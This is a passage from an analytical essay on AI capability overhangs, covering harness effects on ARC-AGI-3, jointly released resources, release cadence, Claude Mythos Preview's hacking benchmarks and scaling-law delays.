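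The results across effort settings fit this explanation. In the Standard harness, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so hard thinking apparently makes up for some of the lost memory. In the other harness, effort hardly matters. That could mean that thinking no longer limited the scores, but they were all above 96%, which left little room for an effect to show. The pattern in the Standard harness isn't perfectly regular either, since Astra did better with no effort than with low effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so some of the differences may be noise.

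The scoring rule can also magnify the gap. A model that clears every level but takes 26% more actions than the human baseline on each scores only 63%. A model that matches the baseline on some levels and fails the rest could get the same score, though its shortfall in skill would be very different.

The difference between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, not from progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. Between those two results, the record was 30.2%, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported for Anthropic's model on 24 July. The record had risen by about 7.5 points a month from March to July. On that trend it would have reached about 40% when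 Astra came out six weeks later, so Astra was some three months ahead. This estimate is rough, because the trend rests on only two data points and the best score in July was itself about four times the previous one.

ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in capability but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Astra improved less on broader tests. TNW reports that it scored the same as its predecessor on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that the firm replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day.

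### How much slack surrounds a trained model

Other groups have found even larger gains from the harness on the 25 public games. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model each time, the results were:

| Harness | Result |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| The same games with OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| Nvidia's agents, with a memory system and a method for modelling each game | 85.1% |
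| Schema, which has the model write programs describing each game | All 183 levels cleared, in 63% of the human baseline's actions |

The third result is from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) and the fourth is from *Schema* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 also scored 50.2% with Nvidia's agents, whereas OpenAI had reported 0.4% for it on ARC Prize's test.

Memory accounts for only part of such gains. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which software improved the harness while the model stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% without these improvements, 59.3% when only the memory could evolve, and 77.5% when the skills and tools could evolve too. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1%, 25.9% and 38.2%. Opus gained twice as many points as Terra, although both gained about 80% in relative terms.

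Some of this probably reflects human help rather than ability the model already had, since anyone can design a harness around the public games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. By that standard, Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of unused capacity than the highest scores on the public games, because the settings were general and the games were not public.

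Developers can use up this kind of slack almost at once, because they don't have to build a data centre or train a new model. The practical delays that spread out the GPT-3 overhang don't apply. A developer that finds a better way to manage memory can switch it on for every customer in a day. If the constraint had held back everyone's use of Astra, removing it could have produced a jump in capability without a new model.

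But OpenAI says it was already using both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex, so its customers had the better memory even though the benchmark was run without it and scored lower. Developers are unlikely to leave a setting unused for long once they understand it, if it is easy to change and valuable to customers. A large gap can last longer where testers deliberately keep the harness fixed, as ARC Prize does to compare models fairly.

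Models may also start to make up for poor harnesses by writing their own tools. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own code, Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat, and then a model of the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

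## When several overhangs are released together

In the cases above, an obstacle mostly held back one kind of slack, such as o1's spare inference compute or Astra's discarded reasoning. A developer might also gain access to several kinds at once. Suppose it can suddenly use ten times as much hardware, algorithms ten times as efficient, and training data that cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third. If these gains are independent, meaning that each multiplies effective compute by the same factor with or without the others, together they multiply it by 10 × 10 × 3 = 300.

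If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the multiplication becomes an addition. Assume that effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year. The three stocks are then worth

ln(10) / ln(15) + ln(10) / ln(15) + ln(3) / ln(15) = 0.85 + 0.85 + 0.41 = 2.1 years of progress

If developers used all the overhangs at once, the jump would be just big enough to pass a two-year cutoff, though each overhang alone would add less than a year's worth of progress. If developers used them up evenly over two years, progress would be about twice as fast as usual during that time. Over ten years, the overhangs would add only a fifth to the usual pace, which might look like ordinary progress.

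The assumed 15-fold yearly growth combines fivefold growth in training compute with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, which lie between about three- and fourfold. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of around tenfold a year for all software progress, including better data and the later stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, tenfold software progress would make the 300-fold stock equal to 1.5 years of progress, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 years across the interval.

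### Why obstacles might fall together

Three releases rarely coincide by chance. Suppose three obstacles each disappear at a random time in the same ten years. The probability that all three disappear within twelve months of one another is 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³, or 2.8%. At least two disappear within twelve months of each other about half the time, but even the two tenfold stocks together are worth only 1.7 years.

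Overhangs are more likely to be released together when the releases share a cause. After an impressive demonstration, a company's board might approve more chips, more researchers and more data in the same budget. This would remove several obstacles at once, but the gains would still arrive at different times, because engineers can adopt a published algorithm within weeks, while a data centre takes much longer to build. After GPT-3, developers took more than three years to increase their largest training runs a hundredfold.

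There is a stronger reason for coincidence when nobody can profit from any part until all the parts are present. The fifth premise of the market argument then fails for each part, so slack builds up in all of them, and whoever supplies the last missing part releases the whole stock. This is like the minimum model of hardware and software, but with more inputs.

### The O-ring model

Economists have a standard model of production in which one bad part can ruin the rest. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Leaving out capital, which his full formula includes,

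expected output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here n is the number of tasks and B is the output per worker if everyone performs perfectly. Each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after a worker does that task. The hundred-step job described earlier works the same way. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't make up for quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

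Suppose an AI product has three parts, each with a quality of 0.1, and would be worth $1 billion if all three were perfect. Perfecting a part costs $50 million.

| Perfect parts | Value of product | Gain so far | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | – | – |
| One | $10 million | $9 million | $50 million |
| Two | $100 million | $99 million | $100 million |
| Three | $1 billion | $999 million | $150 million |

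A developer that judged each purchase separately would never start, but one that considered the whole plan would pay for all three parts, and the product might go from $1 million to $1 billion in a single release. But if each part cost only $5 million, even the first would pay for itself, and a developer could improve the product one part at a time.

Each part in the table contributes the same tenfold gain, so the steps are equal on a logarithmic scale. Kremer's formula is a product, like the formula for effective compute, so the parts are independent in the sense used above. The bunching appears when the gains are measured in dollars, which is what companies earn, because each tenfold gain then adds more than the one before. The parts would be completely useless on their own only if a missing part had a quality of zero, which would make the whole product zero.

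The same mathematics also gives developers a reason to hurry. In the O-ring model, improving one task is worth more when the other tasks are already done well. Kremer uses this to explain why firms with excellent workers in every job but one will bid the most for an excellent worker in the last. AI companies that already have the chips and the data should likewise spend heavily on finding the missing algorithm. As with the long-range gun, competition should shorten the wait if the companies know roughly what is missing.

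### A steam engine with a part missing

In the 2021 debates about AI takeoff, a commenter used a steam locomotive to explain Yudkowsky's view. If the engine lacks a vital valve, the locomotive moves only as fast as people can push it, perhaps 1 km/h. Once somebody fits the valve, it speeds up to 100 km/h, passing 20 km/h only briefly. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what a 95% complete AGI could do.

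Another commenter replied that real steam engines developed differently. The earliest ones lacked important ideas and wasted most of their fuel, but they could pump water. Thomas Savery, Thomas Newcomen and James Watt each made large improvements, and it was a long time before an engine could move its own weight. A defender of Yudkowsky's view answered that a first version can be poor by later standards and still have an enormous effect, as the first atomic bombs did.

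The locomotive comparison has a more basic weakness. It removes a part from a finished machine that engineers designed around that part. Earlier machines without the part had different designs and worked, though not very well.

Gundlach and colleagues found something similar in language models. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its components with older ones. Multiplying the losses from separate replacements implied that reversing four improvements should have made training 3.55 times less efficient. Reversing all four together made it only 1.33 times less efficient. The researchers suggest that a Model T's engine might similarly perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. The result depends on the method, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 instead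 of 1.33, but both figures are below 3.55. A component can therefore look more indispensable in a finished system than it was during development.

### Three changes at once in optical fibre

Optical fibre is a better historical example of several changes being needed at once. Engineers rate a fibre link by multiplying its data rate by the distance it carries the data. This figure grew through several generations of technology, most of which required one significant change. The fourth generation required three changes that worked only together. It came later than the earlier pattern suggested, and the figure then rose faster than in the other transitions.

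The rise only brought fibre back to its old trend. AI Impacts found no jump in this measure between 1975 and 2000 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Because the gains depended on several advances at once, they came closer together but also later, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Suppose a technology doubles in performance every year through one improvement a year. If its next three improvements work only in combination, performance stays flat for two years and then rises eightfold in the third. That only returns it to the old trend, so it doesn't count as a jump. But someone who knew only about the two flat years would have expected no progress and been very surprised by the rise. In AI, people could easily conclude from such a stall that a method had reached its limit, shortly before it improved a great deal.

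### How AlexNet combined chips, data and networks

AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, is probably the best-known case in AI of several unused resources meeting in one system. All three of its main ingredients were older than the system itself:

- Graphics processors had long been on sale for computer games.
- ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, came out in 2009. According to Pinecone, a database company, most researchers dismissed it as too large. Models of the time struggled with 12 categories of object, and ImageNet had 22,000.
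- Convolutional networks, which search for the same small visual patterns all over an image, went back at least to LeNet, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates to 1998.

*When Machine Vision Went Critical* attributes the breakthrough to the combination of the dataset, the processors and the new network design.

The yearly ImageNet contest shows how large the advance was. A program could name five objects for each photograph, and the judges counted an error if none was right. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet's was 16.4%, while every other team in 2012 still got at least 25% wrong. (Some accounts give AlexNet 15.3%, the result of a version that also trained on extra images.)

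The error rate fell by 2.4 points in the year before AlexNet and by 9.4 points the following year, when AlexNet appeared. That was 3.9 years' progress at the earlier rate, so AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at about three years ahead of the earlier trend. The jump is four years if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is measured by the inverse. AI Impacts finds those two scales more plausible, because reducing errors from 50% to 49% should be easier than reducing them from 2% to 1%.

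All three figures reach the cutoff of two or three years, which seems more useful for AI than the ten years AI Impacts uses. But the two earlier contest results are too few to show the shape of the curve or how far a new result would normally fall from it. The other teams' results in 2012 suggest that older methods had nearly stopped improving, in which case the jump was larger than three years.

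AlexNet's ingredients each had some value on their own. Gamers had paid for the processors, and older methods had already learned enough from ImageNet to lower the error rate between 2010 and 2011. But the ingredients were worth much more together, which fits the O-ring model better than the locomotive. All of them were available by the end of 2009, and AlexNet took three more years partly because researchers doubted that so much data would help.

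Reinforcement learning on language models is a more recent example. It can't improve a model much if the model never finds a correct answer. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the method started to work partly because the underlying models had become good enough to earn some reward from the beginning.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each training problem. The share of problems on which it succeeds at least once depends on its chance of success per attempt:

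| Chance per attempt | Problems with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 5% | 96% |

The training method needs a good base model, but this need weakens gradually. A model with a 1% chance of success already produces plenty of successes for the method to use. That may be one reason o1-preview, despite its novelty, was less than two years ahead of trend on the ECI.

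### Algorithms that gain more from more hardware

The 300-fold calculation is based on the assumption that the better algorithms give a tenfold gain however much hardware the developer has. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. They trained small models of both types at many sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers extrapolated to the training runs of 2017 and estimated a ratio of about 77.

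Moving from LSTMs to Transformers changed the slope of the scaling curve as well as shifting it sideways, so the ratio of compute the two need to reach the same loss varies with scale. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, the researchers found that loss falls as C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. Giving a Transformer ten times the compute therefore reduces this remaining loss by the same proportion as giving an LSTM 10^(0.093 / 0.067), or about 24, times as much.

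Suppose the algorithmic stock in the 300-fold example is of this kind, and is worth a factor of ten on today's hardware. Ten times the hardware then contributes a factor of 24 instead of ten, measured against the old algorithm. With the factor of three from the data, the total becomes 10 × 24 × 3, or about 730.

Such algorithms seem to have been very important in the past. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that, at the compute typical of 2023, that year's algorithms were 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. At 10^16 operations, which is tiny by today's standards, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

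The large figure is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction moves it as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Epoch AI, commenting on an earlier version of the work, objected that it extrapolated across five orders of magnitude and that the effect of scale might change with scale. Epoch AI also pointed out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

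### Gains that overlap

Other interactions make the gain from a joint release smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains between their LSTM and their modern Transformer and got 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9, lower by a factor of 2.7. If an analyst estimates a tenfold algorithmic stock by multiplying the gains from separately tested tricks, the real stock might be only 3.6-fold by the same ratio.

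Gains from data and algorithms may overlap too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven training recipes with seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. They call the gains "mostly independent" because simply adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

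Their yearly figures make the two gains look less independent. Efficiency grew 1.24-fold a year from recipes and 1.51-fold from data, which would multiply to 1.87-fold, but the measured gain from both changes together was only 1.57-fold. Over six years, the combined gain is 15-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 3.7 and 12.0 would give 44-fold. An additive formula can fit most of the 49 combinations well and still miss when both the recipe and the data are newest, which is the case that matters for a joint release.

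The following table applies each of these results to the 300-fold example:

| How the stocks interact | Combined gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 300 times | 2.1 |
| Algorithms gain from scale, as Transformers did | 730 times | 2.4 |
| Algorithmic tricks overlap, as in the LSTM comparison | 110 times | 1.7 |
| Data and algorithms overlap, as in the recipe experiment | 100 times | 1.7 |

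The combined gain varies sevenfold, but the years of progress it represents vary much less. Whether the release passes a two-year cutoff still depends on the interactions. The experiments behind the table also used far less compute than leading developers do, and the balance may be different at their scale. Patel and Han expect careful selection of data to matter less for large models. They think better model designs have been valuable mainly because they make large amounts of compute usable at all, for example by keeping training stable. For a developer with a huge stock of idle chips, the relationship between chips and model designs would then be closer to joint need than to independence.

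Combined estimates can also count the same gain twice. As developers train larger models, the measured advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything. The same models show no algorithmic progress when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer. If the gain from accumulated algorithmic improvements is measured at the larger scale and then multiplied by the gain from extra hardware, part of the hardware's contribution appears in both factors.

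### How more compute can expose better algorithms

If an algorithm's benefit grows with compute, the overhang from not having discovered it grows whenever developers buy more chips. Discovering it would then release hardware and algorithmic overhangs together. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that an algorithm that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if researchers found it later, when they had more compute. With the slopes measured for Transformers and LSTMs, that change would take about 8,400 times as much compute, or between five and six years if compute grew fivefold a year.

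A larger advantage is harder to miss, though. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without Transformers. Even a badly built Transformer might then beat an LSTM by a factor of a hundred, so researchers would probably not overlook the idea for long.

Researchers would have to test a new algorithm at a large enough scale to see that it helps. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm might even make small models worse while improving large ones, in which case a small-scale test would lead researchers to reject it. A developer that suddenly received a hundred times more hardware could discover several such algorithms in quick succession. But it would have to run the experiments first, so most of the algorithmic gains would probably come some time after the gain from the hardware.

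## Training runs and model generations as steps

Developers put most new chips, data and algorithms to use by training a new model, and customers get the whole improvement on the day the model is released. Capability therefore rises in steps even if the resources behind it grow smoothly.

### Why models arrive in lumps

A training run has to finish before the developer can sell the result. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days with a hundred times the compute of its last one. If it uses compute at a constant rate, the new model matches its finished predecessor's total after one day and reaches ten times that total after ten days. Engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, so models at these intermediate levels do exist, but only briefly, inside the company, and without the later stages of training that make a model useful.

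Data centre capacity also arrives in steps, because nobody can train on a large cluster until the power, chips and network all work. Developers can partly get around this limit by combining clusters. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, on how the company trained GPT-4.5, its large model of February 2025. OpenAI was aiming for another tenfold increase, and no single cluster had enough compute, so it spread the run over several.

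Companies also choose when to release a finished model. They may hold it back for safety tests or rush its release because a rival is ahead.

The size of a step depends on how fast the inputs grow and how long the developer waits:

step = (growth per year)^(years since the last model)

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the joint-release example, and the ECI rises by 14 points a year, the steps are:

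| Time between models | Step in effective compute | Step on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.4 times | 1.9 points |
| Six months | 3.9 times | 7 points |
| 18 months | 58 times | 21 points |
| Three years | 3,375 times | 42 points |

All of these steps follow the trend. The trend predicts a 58-fold step after 18 months, so AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of zero, even though users get a year and a half of progress in a day. If the same step came only seven weeks after the last model, it would be a jump of almost 1.4 years. People can prepare more easily for a large step that arrives on schedule than for one that arrives early.

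Competition makes the steps smaller. If five equally good developers each release a model every 18 months, and the releases are evenly staggered, the best available model improves every 3.6 months, by a factor of about 2.3 each time.

### Seventeen changes at the top

The release record since 2023 is much closer to the seven-week row than the 18-month row. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the lead on the ECI from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest was o1's, at 98 days.

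In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the median gain over the previous record is 2.0 points, close to the 1.9 expected over seven weeks. The two largest gains came from the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini added 6.6 points in September 2024, and the full o1 added another 6.0 in December. In the almost 18 months from o1 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, eleven models raised the record by a total of 19.8 points, and none added more than 3.2.

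The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the recent steps as faster but smaller. That is true compared with the steps to o1 or GPT-4. GPT-4 scored about 13 points more than a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous generation. But the four models that took the lead just before o1-mini each added only 0.3 to 1.2 points, so the steps have not shrunk steadily.

Some of these changes at the top may not be real. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, and revises old scores as it adds benchmarks. In one edition of the index, Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and never led, but in the September edition it was 0.8 points ahead.

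The phrase "changed hands" is also a little misleading, because in eight of the 17 cases in the September data, a developer overtook its own model. The intervals are therefore short partly because companies compete and partly because each company updates its models more often.

### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

Frequent updates became easier when developers found that post-training was a cheaper way to improve a model they already had. Post-training follows pretraining and includes the reinforcement learning behind o1. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), until recently most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From about September 2024, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

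Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. The market argument depends on spending rising in small steps, and the new methods made much smaller steps worthwhile. A developer could also repeat post-training without repeating pretraining, so it could have something to release without waiting for a new cluster.

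Each earlier GPT generation used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. A speculative estimate in Epoch AI's data puts GPT-5's training compute at about three times GPT-4's. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the earlier pattern, about fifteen times the estimate in Epoch's data.

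Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods could match a given performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, which explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model because post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training data, which takes time to collect. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models had been better at coding and people had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023.

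GPT-5 was a small step. It scored 150.0 on the ECI, 2.5 points above the previous record and almost exactly on the line that Epoch AI later fitted to reasoning models. It scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier. That would have been an enormous step if nobody had released anything in between, but nine other models had held the record during that time.

GPT-4.5 shows that a bigger run doesn't guarantee a bigger step. It scored 137.6, only about two points above the line for models without reasoning and five points below o1, which had already been released.

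### Did Claude Mythos Preview leave the trend?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and made available only to selected organisations, is the strongest candidate for a step that departed from the trend. Most of the evidence for a large departure comes from its performance at hacking.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) labels each task in one of its test suites with the time a human expert would need. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with a limit on how much text the model may process. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, "substantially exceeded" both trends.

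AISI can't measure the excess well because its tasks are too short. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. As a rough estimate, if Mythos Preview's 80% length is eight hours, that is 30 times AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 16 minutes in September 2025. An increase of that size is almost five doublings, which would take 23 months at the February rate but took little more than six months, so the jump would be about 1.4 years. It would be smaller if another model was ahead of Sonnet 4.5 at hacking in September, and larger if Mythos Preview can handle much longer tasks.

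AISI also runs simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks to which the attacker already has access. One of them, *The Last Ones*, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The newsletter *Welcome to April 16, 2026* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The advance looks sudden when only full completions count but much smaller with partial credit, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

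A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also finished a second, previously unsolved attack in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to tell how much of the improvement on the first attack was luck. Still, AISI concludes that a notable jump doesn't always need a new model release. Frequent checkpoints can therefore break a large step into smaller ones, if someone outside the company can test them.

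Other measures of hacking also show a large advance. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and called Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that disclosures of severe software vulnerabilities in June 2026 were more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview, though that number also depends on how many people were looking for flaws.

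A chart from the research nonprofit METR showed that Mythos Preview could complete software tasks of about sixteen hours half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people overreacted to the chart. He objects that 50% is a low bar and that software is not general intelligence. He adds that, on a graph of the ECI by the writer Ramez Naam, Mythos Preview is "not actually far off trend."

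The first objection is weak against AISI's results, which use an 80% reliability threshold and include long tasks that the model never failed. The point about breadth is much stronger. AISI found that even on METR's software tasks, including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time at 80% reliability only from 4.2 to 4.0 months.

The ECI evidence is harder to judge because Epoch AI's public data contain no score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic computes its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks. It reported that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier models, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the jump equals 0.43 years, or about five months, of progress at that rate. On Epoch AI's index, the 90% prediction range for the next record extended to about 4.6 points above its trend line in early April. If the two scales matched,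 Mythos Preview would be just outside that range. They may not match, because *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

According to another summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic also found that its progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, and attributed this to human research. Anthropic calculates the ratio by splitting the trend at an earlier model and dividing the slope after the split by the slope before it. The ratio depends heavily on where the split falls. If a model is 5.8 points above a line that rises by 13.6 points a year, the ratio is about 1.9 when the later segment is six months long and about 3.6 when it is two months long. With so few models after the split, the ratio can't show whether there was a single jump or a lasting acceleration.

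Later models suggest that the general advance was a one-off, or at least that it didn't spread quickly. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out the same month and was only one point above the company's old trend line. Fable 5 set a public record in June but was half a point above Epoch AI's trend. By mid-August no public model had beaten it, and the trend had risen two points above the record. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests, based partly on leaked information, that Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors, so the faster progress might be temporary.

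There may have been another large advance since then. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, lists a record score of 174 on an undated page. A score that high would be above Epoch AI's 90% range until about the second week of November 2026 and inside it after that. But the figures may not be comparable, because Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch AI's September data list its original version at 126.

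Mythos Preview was probably a jump of several months in general ability and of perhaps a year or more in hacking. Hacking may have gained more because a computer can check whether an attack worked, which makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. AISI leaves open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

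### What could make the steps large again

Post-training can provide small steps cheaply only for a short time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would reach 100% in eight months. Scaling it further would no longer be cheap, as Ord argued about reinforcement learning, and developers may again have to wait for new clusters.

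Developers have built up some unused room to scale up training. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. If their compute had grown fivefold a year, as it did for the largest runs, they would have used 56 times as much as GPT-4. The gap is about 19-fold, or 1.1 years of progress at 15-fold a year. Closing it would take a run of about 1.2 × 10^27 operations, which would cost about $1.2 billion at Grok 4's cost per operation.

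If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI mainly lacked post-training methods and data that would work at that scale, rather than money. Once it has them, a single model could use much of the unused capacity, and Epoch AI expects GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI would probably test the methods on smaller models first, so some of the gain would appear in those models.

A larger training run alone would be unlikely to produce a jump of two years. At 15-fold growth a year, the run would have to be 225 times larger than the trend predicts. Even a run with 225 times Grok 4's compute would cost about $110 billion at the same price per unit of compute, and the trend now predicts runs larger than Grok 4's.

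Steps could also become larger again without a larger training run, if developers released models less often. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes a race in which developers release something every two to six weeks, so even a broad advance might not keep a developer in the lead for four weeks. If most competitors fell behind and the remaining leader went back to one generation every 18 months, each new model would be a 58-fold step, with the underlying rate of progress unchanged.

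## Delays in recognising what unused capacity is worth

Developers can only use what they know is worth using, however often they release models. Chips, text or a better training method may go unused for years because nobody has noticed their value. The market argument doesn't cover such cases because it assumes people can see the unused capacity.

### Engineers, managers and investors

Suppose a new way of training becomes worth using in 2020. Engineers take until 2021 to find out that it works. Managers then have to believe that it will keep working at a much larger scale, and they approve a big budget in 2022. If the company can't pay for everything itself, outside investors also have to see the value, which they do in 2024, four years after the method became worth using.

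How quickly capability rises once someone recognises what unused capacity is worth depends on who that person is. Engineers who learn that a setting was wrong can change it in their next training run, on chips they already have. Managers can take chips from other projects within weeks, but have to wait for new ones. Investors supply only money, which others must then turn into buildings, power and chips. A jump is therefore most likely when engineers are the ones who had been slow to recognise the value. After GPT-3, most of the hesitation was among managers, and companies took years to use up the unused capacity.

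One company's delay doesn't hold back the frontier if a rival is quicker. Suppose ten developers would each notice a method after three years on average, independently and with the same chance every month. The first of them would notice it after less than four months on average. So a long delay at the frontier usually means that the developers are all making the same mistake.

### How slack grows while nobody notices it

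Suppose the amount of a resource that is worth using grows by a factor g every year, but people use only the amount that was worth using L years ago. Then

overhang = g^L

If g is 3 and L is 2, a developer in 2026 uses the amount that made sense in 2024 but could use nine times as much.

| Delay | g = 1.3 | g = 3 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 9 times | 25 times |
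| 3 years | 2.2 times | 27 times | 125 times |
| 5 years | 3.7 times | 243 times | 3,125 times |

If the delay vanishes and developers use everything at once, they gain L years of growth in that resource. Capability advances by less than L years, because it also depends on other things. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, as assumed earlier, a ninefold overhang equals ln(9) / ln(15), or 0.8 years of progress. With g at 3, a two-year jump in capability would require a delay of almost five years.

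In the 2021 debates about AI takeoff, one commenter thought that such delays made sudden change more likely. A better technology often starts out worse than the old one, so few people invest in it, which leaves more room for rapid improvement when people switch. Early cars, for example, got little attention from people who had put their money into horses. Another participant answered that cars replaced horses slowly, after many bad cars had been built.

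A neglected technology also tends to improve more slowly. If nobody pays for better cars, g stays small throughout the delay. The exception is when somebody else pays for the improvement, as gamers did with graphics chips.

### Why recognition usually starts a climb

Before people recognise the slack, their use of it grows at the same rate g as the amount worth using, only L years behind. Suppose it grows h-fold a year afterwards. The absorption formula, with a limit that itself grows g-fold a year, becomes

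T = L × ln(g) / ln(h / g)

In the earlier example of a ninefold overhang, the gap never closes if use keeps growing threefold a year, and the change of mind has no visible effect. If use grows fivefold a year, developers need 4.3 years to close the gap, and at tenfold they need 1.8 years. Even at a hundredfold, they need seven and a half months.

A sudden jump requires money, chips and skilled people to move much faster than before. Money can move in a day, but chips and people can move that quickly only if they are already at hand and assigned to less useful work.

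### The scaling rule that experts got wrong for two years

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on model size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Twenty-six months later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that N and D should grow at about the same rate, roughly as C^0.5.

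For ten times the compute, the first rule makes the model about 5.5 times larger and the second makes it 3.2 times larger. After a thousandfold increase in compute, a model sized by the first rule is about five times too large. The mistake has little effect on small models, but the effect grows with model size.

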